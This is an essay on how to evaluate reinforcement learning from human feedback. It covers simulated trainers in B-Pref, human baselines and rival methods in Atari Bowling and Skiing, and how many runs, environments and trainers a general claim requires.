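*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith et al., 2021) is a benchmark built around simulated trainers with human-like faults. Its four tasks are making a two-legged robot walk, making a four-legged robot walk, pressing a button with a robot arm, and sweeping an object into a hole with a robot arm. The simulated trainer chooses between two clips using the Bradley–Terry model, with the difference between the clips' scores multiplied by a number, β. The higher β is, the more reliably the trainer prefers the higher-scoring clip. A clip's score is its total reward, with a reward k steps before the end multiplied by γᵏ. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps before the end counts for 35% of its value. *B-Pref* defines six trainers, five of which have one fault each.

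| Trainer | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with more reward |
| Stoc | Uses β = 1, so it errs more often when the totals are close |
| Mistake | Reverses 10% of its answers |
| Skip | Discards a pair if both clips earned too little |
| Equal | Reports a tie if the totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip (γ = 0.9) |

Over ten runs per condition, PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO, an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method, in most environments, especially with the robot arm. PEBBLE first explores without any reward and later rescores its stored experience each time the learned reward changes. Wrong answers from the simulated trainers Stoc and Mistake often hurt both methods badly. These errors changed the scores more clearly than the ranking, but a ranking of only two methods has little room to change.

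Skipping and ties did much less damage. On the four-legged robot, they gave better results than the Oracle's perfect answers. This suggests that people should be free to skip a pair or call it a tie, though they may skip different pairs than the program does.

The environment also affected which design choices looked good. On the four-legged robot, asking about pairs where the model was uncertain worked better than asking at random. Ibarz and colleagues had found no such benefit in Atari games.

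B-Pref is limited as a test of reward shaping because its agents read joint positions and similar measurements instead of images, and its tasks give reward at every step. Human feedback is most useful when reward is rare, a case B-Pref doesn't test. The Stoc trainer's reliability also depends on the scale of the reward. If two clips differ by 0.3, it picks the better one 57% of the time. If every reward is multiplied by ten, it picks the better one 95% of the time, although the clips are no easier to judge.

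### Do simulated results carry over to people?

Researchers still use the faults that B-Pref builds into its simulated trainers. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (July 2026) adapts them to good-or-bad labels. But several recent papers question whether these faults resemble the mistakes people make. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that errors depend on what the clips contain. People may confuse two similar clips much more often than two different ones, whereas B-Pref's Mistake trainer is as likely to reverse an easy answer as a hard one.

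A more basic objection is that people may not be trying to add up reward at all. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) draws on earlier research which found that people's choices are better predicted by regret, meaning how far the agent's behaviour falls short of the best it could have done, than by summed reward. In Atari Bowling, for example, one clip might show a strike whose points have yet to arrive, while another shows a miss just as the points for an earlier strike appear. A program that adds up reward would rank the miss higher, but a person would prefer the strike.

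In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with the total reward displayed above each one. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the clip with less reward because the other looked clumsy or indirect. Seeing the totals probably made some of their answers agree with the program's, so people who couldn't see the totals might have disagreed with the program more often.

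Training may make people judge more as a preference model assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), people learned to compare clips by regret and then labelled 50 pairs. Rewards learned from their labels led to near-optimal behaviour more often than rewards learned from a control group's. Teaching people to add up reward worked comparatively poorly. A simulated trainer based on regret may therefore be a better stand-in for people, especially trained ones, but calculating regret requires knowing the best possible behaviour.

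Direct comparisons are more encouraging. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score over seven datasets of 78.6 with simulated labels and 75.5 with human ones. With human labels, the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8 on one dataset for a two-legged walker but hardly changed on the robot-arm tasks. Two of the simulated results are identical, including their standard deviations, which may be a copying error. The comparison also covers only one method, so it can't show whether several methods would rank in the same order under human and simulated labels.

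Two studies provide some evidence on rankings. Muslimani and Taylor tested SDP, a technique that first trains the reward model on poor behaviour labelled with the lowest possible reward. With simulated comparisons, adding SDP to four algorithms in nine environments significantly improved 23 of the 36 combinations and significantly harmed none. They then had 16 people train agents using PEBBLE, with and without SDP. SDP helped in both tasks, and in one of them, balancing a pole on a cart, it did about as well with people as with simulated comparisons. Kharyal and colleagues' method, R4, also beat its rival with both simulated and human ratings.

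In both studies, the researchers' own method clearly beat an older one. Simulated trainers may be less reliable for choosing between methods that perform similarly. Both studies also replaced the environment reward and used recorded clips, so they don't test whether simulated rankings hold for live reward shaping.

Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 papers on learning from preferences published between 2012 and 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested their methods with people other than the authors. Of the papers that involved people, only 41% included non-experts.

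### Screen with programs, confirm with people

In *CREW*, Zhang and colleagues recommend simulated feedback only for finding bugs, since it relies on knowledge that wouldn't be available in a new task. That is too strict for a first round of tests, where a simulated trainer can show with little effort which methods fail when feedback is late or wrong. But simulated results shouldn't be used to support claims about people without a second round of tests with human trainers.

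1. Before any training, define the group of environments and record the exact version of each. Include some where the learner already does well without feedback. Ask a few people to judge sample clips, and exclude tasks that they can't follow.
2. Run every method with several simulated trainers. One should be accurate, one should make random mistakes, one should confuse similar behaviour, and one should have a slightly different goal, such as avoiding deaths that the game doesn't punish. For live feedback, the programs should also respond late and sometimes stay silent.
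3. Choose the environments for the human trial by a rule written before the screening results are known. A random draw from the full list is the simplest. If the budget allows, add an environment where the simulated trainers disagreed about which method was best.
4. Recruit trainers who did not help to design the method. On the same environments, run a simulated trainer that gives the same amount of feedback on the same schedule, along with the learner without feedback.
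5. Report every environment chosen in step 3, including any where feedback made no difference or did harm.

The screening should not eliminate a method just because it does badly with one simulated trainer, since people gave better feedback than the program in Ant and Enduro. If the methods rank in the same order with human and simulated trainers on the environments they share, the simulated results for the other environments are more credible. If the order differs, the human results should determine the ranking on the shared environments, and the ranking on the rest remains unknown.

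## Choosing the human score and the rival methods to compare with

After choosing environments and trainers, researchers still have to decide what counts as a good score. They usually compare the agent with a person and with other algorithms, and both comparisons depend on which human score and which algorithms they choose. For example, FRESH's average of 187 in Atari Bowling is well above human level by one common standard but little more than halfway to it by another.

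### Three kinds of human score

*Deep TAMER* compares the agents with the people who trained them. Each of the nine trainers played two ten-frame games before the training session, so the human average comes from 18 games by people who were still getting used to Bowling. This is the right comparison for showing that people can train an agent to play better than they do, but it is a poor guide to how well people can play, because the trainers might have improved a good deal if they had spent the 15-minute training session playing instead.

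Most Atari research takes its human scores from a professional games tester, whose results Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues published in 2015 with their results for DQN. The tester practised each game for about two hours and then played it around 20 times, for up to five minutes a time. The tester used the same emulator as the agent, with the sound off, and could not pause or save the game. These conditions were close to the agent's, but the scores come from one person with about two hours of practice per game. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, treat the scores as a standard for reasonable play and accept that they may underestimate what people can do.

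Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, propose using world records as the human score instead. They found records for 58 of 61 Atari games on Twin Galaxies, a website that keeps video-game records. On a scale where random play is 0% and the tester is 100%, the median record was about 4,400%. Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, had a median of about 200%, which suggests superhuman play, but its median was 4.2% when the records were set as 100%.

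Records are also a problematic baseline because a record is one person's best game, whereas researchers normally report an agent's average. Many record holders also played for several hours, while researchers often stop an agent after 30 minutes. This difference in playing time matters less in Bowling and Skiing, which end by themselves, than in games where a good player can continue almost indefinitely.

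The rules also vary between scoreboards. Atari Compendium's *ATARI VCS/2600 Scoreboard*, for example, allows pausing and automatic firing, and accepts photographs of the screen as proof. The game settings may differ too. According to Atari Archive, Bowling has three control settings, one of which lets the player steer the ball all the way down the lane. A score from that setting wouldn't be a fair target for an agent that can steer each ball only once.

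### FRESH on two human scales

To compare scores across games, researchers calculate a human-normalised score:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

The table applies this to FRESH, using the random, tester and record scores that Toromanoff and colleagues list.

| | Bowling | Skiing |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 23.48 | −16,267.91 |
| Professional tester | 160.7 | −4,336.9 |
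| World record | 300 | −3,272 |
| FRESH | 187 | −4,400 |
| FRESH, with the tester as 100% | 119% | 99.5% |
| FRESH, with the record as 100% | 59% | 91% |

In Bowling, FRESH scores 163.52 points more than random play. The human tester's margin over random play is 137.22 points and the record's is 276.52, so FRESH achieves 119% of the tester's margin and 59% of the record's.

The 91% in Skiing makes FRESH look better than it was because random play scores so badly. A Skiing score is the time taken plus five seconds for each missed gate, expressed as a negative number. FRESH's total time, including penalties, was about 34% longer than the record. Toromanoff and colleagues had to convert the Skiing record from another form, so it is less certain than the Bowling record.

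Xiao and colleagues report that FRESH beats a human expert by 21.4% in Bowling, which implies an expert score of 154. They cite the 2015 DQN paper for their human scores, but the tester's Bowling score there is 154.8. They seem to have dropped the decimal, since FRESH's lead over 154.8 is 20.8%. Toromanoff and colleagues cite the same paper for a human score of 160.7, but that figure comes from a later set of human scores, which Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also use. FRESH's lead over 160.7 is only 16.4%.

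These are plain percentages of the human score and aren't interchangeable with normalised ones. Subtracting the random score from both scores changes the lead over 154.8 to 25%. The choice of formula affects the result about as much as the choice between the two tester scores, but FRESH is ahead in every case.

The Skiing baseline can't come from the 2015 paper, which covered 49 games but not Skiing. Xiao and colleagues probably took it from one of the later papers that extended the set to 57 games and list a score of −4,336.9. FRESH's −4,400 is about 1.5% worse, so it is fair to say that it "does as well as a human expert" if the expert is the tester.

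### Agents that needed no trainer

Agents can score well at Bowling without a person's help. One had already done so before FRESH was compared with its rivals, and others have since. The comparison made human help look necessary because the best score among the rivals that learned from the game's points alone was 70.5.

| Agent | Training frames | Bowling | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRESH (2020), with human feedback | Not given | 187 | −4,400 |
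| MuZero (2019) | 20 billion | 260.13 | −29,968.36 |
| Agent57 (2020) | 1 billion | 34.00 | −25,261.49 |
| Agent57 (2020) | 90 billion | 240.33 | −4,289.49 |
| MEME (2022) | 200 million | 261.83 | −3,401.56 |
| MEME (2022) | 1 billion | 261.74 | −3,273.43 |

MuZero learns a model of the game and uses it to plan. It came close to a perfect score in Bowling but did far worse than random play in Skiing, which shows why one game isn't enough. Agent57 was the first agent to beat the tester in all 57 games. The paper that introduced it gives final scores of 251.18 in Bowling and −4,202.60 in Skiing, slightly better than those in the table.

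MEME builds on Agent57 and needs much less training. Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, report that it passed the tester's score in all 57 games within 390 million frames, compared with 78 billion for Agent57. After a billion frames, its average score in Skiing almost exactly matched the world record. They tuned MEME's settings on eight games that included Skiing but not Bowling, so the Skiing result is a less independent test than the Bowling result.

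Agent57 succeeded partly by giving more weight to later points. It learns a family of policies with discount factors from 0.99 to 0.9999, and a controller learns which of them earn the most points. At 0.9999, points that arrive 200 steps late keep 98% of their value, compared with 13% at 0.99. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also tested R2D2, a simpler agent that Agent57 builds on, with a high discount factor. It averaged −4,596 in Skiing, not far behind FRESH.

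How an agent treats large rewards also matters. Many agents, including the one in FRESH, clip each reward to between −1 and 1. Toromanoff and colleagues found that an agent trained this way learned to avoid strikes and spares in Bowling. In their account, ten strikes in a row earn a single reward of 300, which clipping cuts to 1, while an agent that knocks down a few pins at a time earns a reward of 1 repeatedly. Agent57 and MEME compress large values instead of clipping them, so a strike is still worth more than a single pin.

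The trainer's feedback may therefore have helped FRESH partly by compensating for a short horizon and clipped rewards. A programmer can change both settings without asking anyone to watch the agent play. The feedback can still be useful, but 70.5 was an easy score to beat.

### Why the best agents stop short of 300

The best Bowling averages level off at around 260 to 265, although the world record is 300. *Deep TAMER* gives the maximum score as 270, because the game allows no extra balls after the tenth frame. But Atari Archive describes a cartridge with bonus rolls and a maximum of 300.

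The ordinary rules of bowling account for the difference. A strike earns ten points plus the pins from the next two rolls, so in a game made up entirely of strikes, each of the first eight frames earns 30. With bonus rolls, the last two frames also earn 30 each, for a total of 300. Without them, the ninth frame has only one roll after it and earns 20, and the tenth earns 10:

8 × 30 + 20 + 10 = 270

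The most likely explanation is that the research software ends the game after the tenth frame, before the bonus rolls that the original cartridge allows. In one set of tests, MEME averaged 264.73 with a standard deviation of only 0.89 between runs, as one would expect from agents scoring close to a maximum of 270.

If 270 is the ceiling, no agent can reach a record of 300. Setting 100% at 270 instead of 300 raises FRESH's normalised score from 59% to 66% and MEME's from 86% to 97%. Using 300 would therefore make MEME seem further from the best possible score than it is.

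### Final score and speed

Agent57 and MEME reached high scores in Bowling without a human trainer. This doesn't contradict *Deep TAMER*, which is mainly about speed. After a billion frames, Agent57 still averaged only 34, whereas the Deep TAMER agents passed their trainers in about seven minutes.

How much faster Deep TAMER is depends on the unit. The table compares its training session with MEME's first 200 million frames.

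| | Deep TAMER | MEME |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions made in the game | About 18,000 | 50 million |
| Time on the clock | 15 minutes | About 4 hours |
| Trainer's time | 15 minutes, plus practice | None |
| Average Bowling score | Around 180 | 261.83 |

The 18,000 decisions come from 15 minutes at 20 steps a second. MEME chooses an action every four frames, so 200 million frames contain 50 million decisions, about 2,800 times as many. Kapturowski and colleagues ran many copies of the game at once on specialised chips and collected about 13,000 frames a second, so the 200 million frames took four hours. At the console's normal speed of 60 frames a second, they would take 39 days.

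The Deep TAMER column leaves out its pretraining. The MEME column uses 200 million frames because Kapturowski and colleagues reported scores at that point, but MEME may have passed 180 much earlier.

For a video game, four hours without a trainer is probably better than 15 minutes with one. But nobody can speed up a physical robot, and few laboratories can afford a hundred copies, so the number of decisions matters most. A few minutes of a person's attention could save weeks of practice.

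FRESH may also compare better on learning speed than on final score. Its agents learned Bowling in about 175 games, after 100 games of random play. If a game lasts no more than five minutes, or 18,000 frames, those 275 games total at most 5 million frames, a fortieth of MEME's 200 million. Xiao and colleagues don't report the actual number of frames.

A claim about speed is easiest to check if researchers pick a target score before training, such as the tester's 160.7, and report how many frames, how many hours and how many minutes of human attention each method took to reach it. They should count any run that never reaches the target as a failure, since averaging only the successful runs would make an unreliable method look fast.

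Researchers making a claim about final score need to decide in advance when to measure it, because more training doesn't always help. When Kapturowski and colleagues made the game occasionally repeat the agent's previous action, MEME's Bowling average was 264.73 after 200 million frames but only 212.70 after a billion, and the runs differed widely. A researcher who chose the better average afterwards would be reporting a score that was partly due to luck. Toromanoff and colleagues recommend averaging 100 consecutive games at fixed points in training, instead of reporting the best version of the agent found during training.

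### Four comparisons to run

Comparing the agent's score with a person's shows whether the agent is good at the game. Finding out whether the feedback made it good requires comparisons with other learners, and four such comparisons test most of the alternative explanations.

1. **The same learner without feedback.** Only the weight on the human signal changes, to zero. The researcher should spend as much effort tuning this learner as the one with feedback, including its discount factor and its treatment of large rewards. Otherwise the trainer may get the credit for fixing a bad setting.
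2. **The feedback model acting alone.** If the model plays as well by itself as the agent trained on both signals, the environment reward has added nothing and a method like TAMER would be simpler. FRESH passed this test in Skiing.
3. **A hand-written dense reward.** In Atari Bowling, a programmer could pay for the pins as soon as they fall, which is much of what a trainer's "good" conveys. If the program does as well as the trainer, the useful question is which took less time, so the researcher should record how long the programmer needed. GUIDE's maze trials included this comparison, but FRESH's trials did not.
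4. **Rival methods under the same conditions.** Each rival gets the same version of the game, the same set of actions and the same rules for ending an episode. The researcher runs it instead of copying its score from another paper.

The fourth is the most tempting to skip, because published scores are already available. Toromanoff and colleagues measured how misleading these scores can be by retraining Rainbow under stricter conditions. The game repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, so the agent couldn't memorise a fixed sequence of moves. The agent also had to choose among all 18 controller actions instead of only the useful ones, and training no longer treated the loss of one life as the end of a game.

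With the records set as 100%, Rainbow's median fell from 4.20% to 2.61%. That 1.59-point drop is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and its much-improved successor, Rainbow, when both were trained under the same conditions. A copied score can therefore create or hide a difference of about that size.

The difference in action sets favours FRESH in its comparison with Agent57. FRESH's agent chose among only the few useful actions in each game, while Agent57 used the full set of 18 and so had more useless actions to rule out.

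A small study can run the rival methods itself. In 2019, training one agent on one Atari game took about a week on a single graphics processor, so five runs in each of two games would have taken ten processor-weeks per rival. One run in each of the full set of 61 games would have taken more than a year on one processor. Researchers who can't run the rivals can still report scores copied from earlier papers, listing with each score the conditions behind it, including the number of training frames, the set of actions, the time limit, and whether the score is an average or a best result.

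If the trainers' own scores are the baseline, the trainers should play the same version of the game as the agent, through the same screen and controls, after a fixed amount of practice. Reporting each person's average separately also helps. With only two games each, as in *Deep TAMER*, one lucky run of strikes could decide whether an agent "beat its trainer". Ten games each would make the comparison much more reliable and would take perhaps an extra hour per person.

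## How many environments, runs and trainers a general claim needs

If the agent with feedback does better in all four comparisons, how far that result generalises depends on what the researcher repeated. Xiao and colleagues trained FRESH five times in each of two games, Bowling and Skiing. Another hundred runs per game would allow a precise estimate of its average scores in those two games, but would provide almost no evidence about how it would do in a third.

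To show that a method works in one environment, researchers need enough runs there to rule out luck. To show that it performs best on a fixed suite, they need runs in every environment in the suite. If they want to claim that it will perform best in new environments of the same kind, the environments they tested are only a sample, and the number of environments matters more than the number of runs. The trainers are also a sample when a method learns from people.

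### Runs in one environment

The standard calculation needs two numbers: the standard deviation of scores between runs of the same method, σ, and the smallest true difference worth detecting, Δ. The number of runs per method is then

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ² ≈ 16 × (σ/Δ)²

The 1.96 comes from using a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, uses a σ of 5 percentage points. At that σ, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain 99.

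Large gains can be detected with few runs. If success rates in GUIDE's mazes varied by 20 points between runs, about seven runs per method would be enough to detect a lead of 30 points. Eight or nine would be safer, because the formula slightly underestimates how many runs are needed when the number is small. But if Bowling scores also varied by 20 points, detecting a true lead of seven points, the gap between FRESH and Deep TAMER, would take about 129 runs of each.

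These examples use a guess for σ. Researchers can estimate it from a pilot, but an estimate from a very small pilot is unreliable. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, includes 20 runs in each of eight environments. The average width of its confidence intervals fell from about 90% with two runs to 40% with three and 22% with five. But in two environments, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20, because the first three runs happened to have similar results and the next 17 varied more. At ten runs, the width still ranged from about 5% in the easiest environments to 30% in the hardest.

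An average can also hide how many runs failed. In one experiment in *RLDISCOVER* (2026), agents on the mountain car task either reached the top, scoring about −130, or failed, scoring −200. Three runs of one learning program averaged −178.6 because two failed, while ten runs of the same program averaged −144.9, with eight successes. If the true failure rate is 20%, about one in ten sets of three runs will include at least two failures. For a task like this, the number of successes is more informative than the mean.

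### Noise from the final test

Part of the variation between runs comes from testing the finished agent. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained 30 agents with memory in their networks and 30 without to find and pick up a red ball on a small grid, then tested every finished agent three more times on the same 64 maps. Testing noise accounted for a quarter of the variation in the gap between the two kinds of agent. Detecting a 10-point gap in success rate would take 11 pairs of runs, and detecting a 5-point gap would take 43.

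Converting scores into yes-or-no verdicts made the results much less reliable. Reveron-Fonseca also recorded whether each agent had "acquired" the task, defined as passing a threshold in two consecutive tests. Repeating the tests changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 agents with memory, and detecting a 10-point difference in the share that acquired the task would take 93 pairs. Deep TAMER's result that six of nine agents beat their trainers also relies on yes-or-no verdicts. Even if all nine were correct, the 95% lower bound on the share of trainers whose agents would beat them is only about 34%.

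Researchers can sometimes need fewer runs if they pair them, starting both methods from the same random seed and analysing the differences in score. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) explains that pairing helps if a seed that is lucky for one method tends to be lucky for the other, which isn't guaranteed. In Reveron-Fonseca's experiment, scores varied by 8.7 points for one kind of agent and 8.2 for the other, and the differences within pairs varied by about 12, as expected if the paired scores were unrelated.

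Pairing by trainer is more promising, because a trainer who gives clear feedback probably helps either method. It takes no extra work when the feedback is recorded, as in Kharyal and colleagues' trial.

### Winning on a suite

The mean and median both have problems as summaries of scores across a suite of environments. Suppose eight runs across several games have normalised scores of 0, 10, 40, 50, 60, 90, 100 and 850. The mean is 150, which is higher than seven of the eight scores. The median is 55, and it would stay the same if the 40 fell to 0. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. In this example, it is (40 + 50 + 60 + 90)/4 = 60.

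They also recommend reporting a bootstrap interval. For each environment, a program draws runs at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, until it has as many as before. It then recalculates the summary score for the whole suite. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval.

To test these tools, Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games. Median scores varied so much that even 50 runs per game left substantial uncertainty. The interquartile mean gave much narrower intervals, which were reliable with about ten runs per game. Intervals for single games were less reliable, and many were still too narrow with 30 runs. With three runs of one game, one bootstrap draw in nine consists of the same run three times, and no draw can have an average outside the range of those three runs.

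If a method that uses human feedback fails completely in a quarter of the environments, the interquartile mean drops those scores, so it doesn't show how bad they were. Agarwal and colleagues suggest also plotting the share of runs above each score, which would reveal the failures. A researcher worried that feedback might do harm should also report the worst environments by name.

### Hundreds of runs, or ten?

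Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, were more pessimistic. They ran each of eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times in each of 14 small classic environments and treated the results as the truth. They then simulated 1,000 experiments at each of several smaller numbers of runs. They concluded that bootstrap intervals are untrustworthy with fewer than 100 runs per algorithm and environment, and that identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of runs unless one was clearly better than the rest.

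The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Jordan and colleagues counted an experiment as a failure if the interval for any algorithm missed the true value, while Agarwal and colleagues checked the interval for one algorithm at a time. Jordan and colleagues also used the mean, because they wanted bad results to count, and had fewer environments to pool. Most trials of human feedback address the easier question of whether one learner does better with feedback than without it. Ten runs per environment may be enough to answer that if the gain is large, but they aren't enough to rank FRESH, GUIDE and action biasing if the three perform similarly.

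Jordan and colleagues recommend spending less effort on ranking algorithms and more on experiments that show how an algorithm works. For reward shaping in a bowling game, a researcher could check whether a trainer's "good" after a strike raises the Q-value of the roll that produced the strike. This check takes far fewer runs than proving a small difference in final score.

### Settings tuned for each environment

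Tuning can also lead to a wrong ranking. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, ran four algorithms with many settings in six small environments, 250 times per combination. From these results they simulated 10,000 papers that used fewer runs and chose the best settings separately for each environment. The table gives the share of simulated papers that ranked the four algorithms incorrectly.

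| Environment | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

Their alternative is to find the single setting with the best average score across all the environments, using as few as three runs of each, and then run that setting many more times. With 250 final runs, the overall ranking was correct in all 10,000 simulated papers. The shared setting lowered scores, and one algorithm that had looked reliable with separate tuning did worse than random play in two environments, which is useful to know for anyone who wants to use it somewhere new. When the setting was chosen on only two of the six environments, the ranking varied widely even with 100 runs.

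Patterson and colleagues also used this procedure to compare two popular ways of adding random exploration in 28 simulated robot tasks. They found no meaningful difference overall, but one way was much better in a single task, Walker Run, so testing only that task would have suggested a large improvement.

FRESH comes closer to this standard than GUIDE because it used nearly the same settings in both its games, while GUIDE's feedback delay differed between tasks. Tuning separately for each environment is legitimate, but it supports only the claim that a method works after tuning. With live feedback, tuning also takes up trainers' time. Trying ten settings three times each, in ten-minute sessions, takes five hours per environment.

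### Predicting wins in new environments

For a claim about new environments, each environment supplies one observation: the method won there or it didn't. The sign test asks how surprising the record would be if each environment were equally likely to favour either side. The probability that one of two equal methods wins in all n environments is

p = 2 × (1/2)ⁿ

The factor of 2 is there because either method could have been the winner.

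Researchers can also estimate how often the method would win across all environments of this kind. If it wins in a share q of them, the probability that it wins in all n tested environments is qⁿ. Setting qⁿ to 0.05 gives q = 0.05^(1/n), the lowest share still reasonably compatible with a perfect record.

| Record | Two-sided p | 95% lower bound on the share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 0.5 | 22% |
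| 3 of 3 | 0.25 | 37% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.063 | 55% |
| 6 of 6 | 0.031 | 61% |
| 10 of 10 | 0.002 | 74% |
| 29 of 29 | below 0.001 | 90% |

A method must win in at least six environments, with no losses, to reach the usual 5% significance level. With one loss, it needs nine environments in total. Showing that a method wins in at least 90% of environments takes 29 environments with no losses, or 46 with one loss.

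FRESH beat the published methods it was compared with in both games tested, and Pref-GUIDE's voting version beat GUIDE in all three tasks. Neither result would be surprising if the methods were equally likely to win in a new environment, no matter how many runs or people each win was based on.

The same calculation applies to runs. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports that, for some agents, all 50 training runs reached the second phase of a task. It gives a 95% interval of 92.9% to 100% for the chance that another run would do so. This is a strong result, but it applies only to that task.

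To show that a method wins in every environment, a study also needs enough runs in each one. Suppose a method truly gains 20 points everywhere, and the measured gain has a standard deviation of 20 points across runs. With three runs per environment, the method has a 96% chance of scoring higher in any one environment but only a 29% chance of doing so in all 29. With ten runs per environment, the chance of winning in all 29 rises to 98%.

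### When the environments aren't a random sample

The sign test and the lower bound both assume that researchers drew the environments independently and at random from the group the claim covers. Choosing environments after seeing the results can make a useless method look excellent. If the method has an even chance of winning in each environment, a researcher who tries ten and reports the best five will have five wins to report 62% of the time. Even a choice made before the experiment can mislead if it isn't random. Xiao and colleagues picked Bowling and Skiing because leading algorithms played them badly, so even the 22% bound doesn't apply to Atari games in general.

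Similar environments are a subtler problem because they tend to give the same answer. If the gains in any two environments have a correlation of ρ, then n environments are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones when estimating the average gain. At ρ = 0.5, ten environments are worth 1.8. GUIDE's two maze tasks share their controls and reward scheme, and if the correlation between them were 0.8 they would be worth 1.1.

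This similarity is hard to judge by eye. Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022), in *Atari-5*, compared the published scores of 62 algorithms across 57 Atari games. The most closely correlated pair was Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, which are both maze chases. The two versions of Hopper also look alike, but Voelcker and colleagues found that algorithms ranked differently on them. They used 30 runs per algorithm, so the difference is unlikely to be due to too few runs.

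DIAYN, the fourth algorithm Voelcker and colleagues tested, ignores the task's reward and tries to learn movements that are easy to tell apart. DIAYN's inventors had reported a variety of dynamic skills on the Gym version of Hopper, where a fall ends the episode, but on the other version the robot settled into different motionless poses. A researcher's conclusion about what DIAYN learns would therefore also have depended on which version of Hopper they used.

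### Can five games stand in for 57?

If many games give similar results, a well-chosen few might be enough. Aitchison and colleagues looked for the five games whose scores best predicted an algorithm's median score over all 57. These five, called Atari-5, are Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q*bert. Their predictions are typically within about 10% of the true median and use less than a tenth of the computation. The seven games in the original DQN paper give an error of about 39%, while Name This Game alone gives 27%.

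Aitchison and colleagues also tested Atari-5 on results from a paper they hadn't used to choose the games. The predicted medians were off by 19% on average, but all in the same direction, so comparisons between algorithms were more accurate than the medians themselves. Two of the four algorithms swapped places in the ranking, but the paper's main conclusion still held.

Atari-5 is a sensible check on whether feedback harms general performance, but a poor test of whether it helps. Scores in its five games are poor predictors of scores in games where exploration is hard, which is where a trainer may help most. No subset can detect an improvement confined to the games it leaves out. Aitchison and colleagues found that Skiing scores correlated at about −0.5 with scores in Alien, Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man and River Raid, so algorithms that did well in those games tended to do worse in Skiing. They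 suggest that Skiing may need novel approaches, partly because agents easily learn to race downhill and ignore the gates. FRESH's success in Skiing is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform in most other games.

The correlations behind Atari-5 also come from algorithms' scores, not from the gains that trainers produce. Two games could be equally hard for DQN while only one is easy for a person to judge. Researchers would need results from feedback methods on many games before they could choose five that represent those gains. Until then, they could use Atari-5 to measure general performance and add games drawn at random from those with sparse or delayed rewards.

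### Splitting a fixed budget

Suppose a laboratory can afford 60 paired runs, each comparing an agent trained with feedback and one trained without. The true gain varies between environments with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the measured gain varies by another 20 points between runs in the same environment. With E environments and R runs in each, the standard error of the average gain in new environments is

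√(20²/E + 20²/(E × R))

More runs shrink only the second term. The table compares two ways to spend the budget.

| Standard error of the estimated gain | 3 environments, 20 runs each | 20 environments, 3 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| In one particular environment | 4.5 points | 11.5 points |
| On average over the environments tested | 2.6 points | 2.6 points |
| On average over new environments of this kind | 11.8 points | 5.2 points |

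The better design depends on the claim. Three environments suit a study of exactly what feedback does in each of them, but they are the wrong choice for predicting its effects elsewhere.

Using only three environments is worse than the standard errors suggest, because the researcher has to estimate the variation between environments from just three results. With that uncertainty included, the 95% interval for the average gain in new environments is about ±51 points with three environments and ±11 with 20. An average gain of 30 points in three environments therefore wouldn't rule out an average of zero in others.

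Bootstrap intervals can hide this problem because the usual kind redraws runs but keeps the same games, so it covers only the claim about the suite. Agarwal and colleagues also redrew the games to estimate what would happen with a different set, and the intervals became much wider. With only two games, as in FRESH's trial, half of the redraws would contain the same game twice.

### Trainers as a third source of variation

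With human feedback, the gain also depends on who gave it. Suppose trainers differ by 20 points as well, and that a good trainer is equally good everywhere. If T people each train one agent in every environment, the standard error for new people and new environments is

√(20²/E + 20²/T + 20²/(E × T))

GUIDE's design, with 50 people and three tasks, gives a standard error of 12.0 points. Almost all of that comes from having just three tasks, and recruiting 500 people would lower it only to about 11.6. The standard error would be 12.6 points whether three people each trained agents in 20 environments or 20 people each trained agents in three. If 60 people each trained one agent, with three people in each of 20 environments, it would fall to 5.8 points. The number of training sessions would still be 60. Researchers would have to recruit more people but teach each of them only one task.

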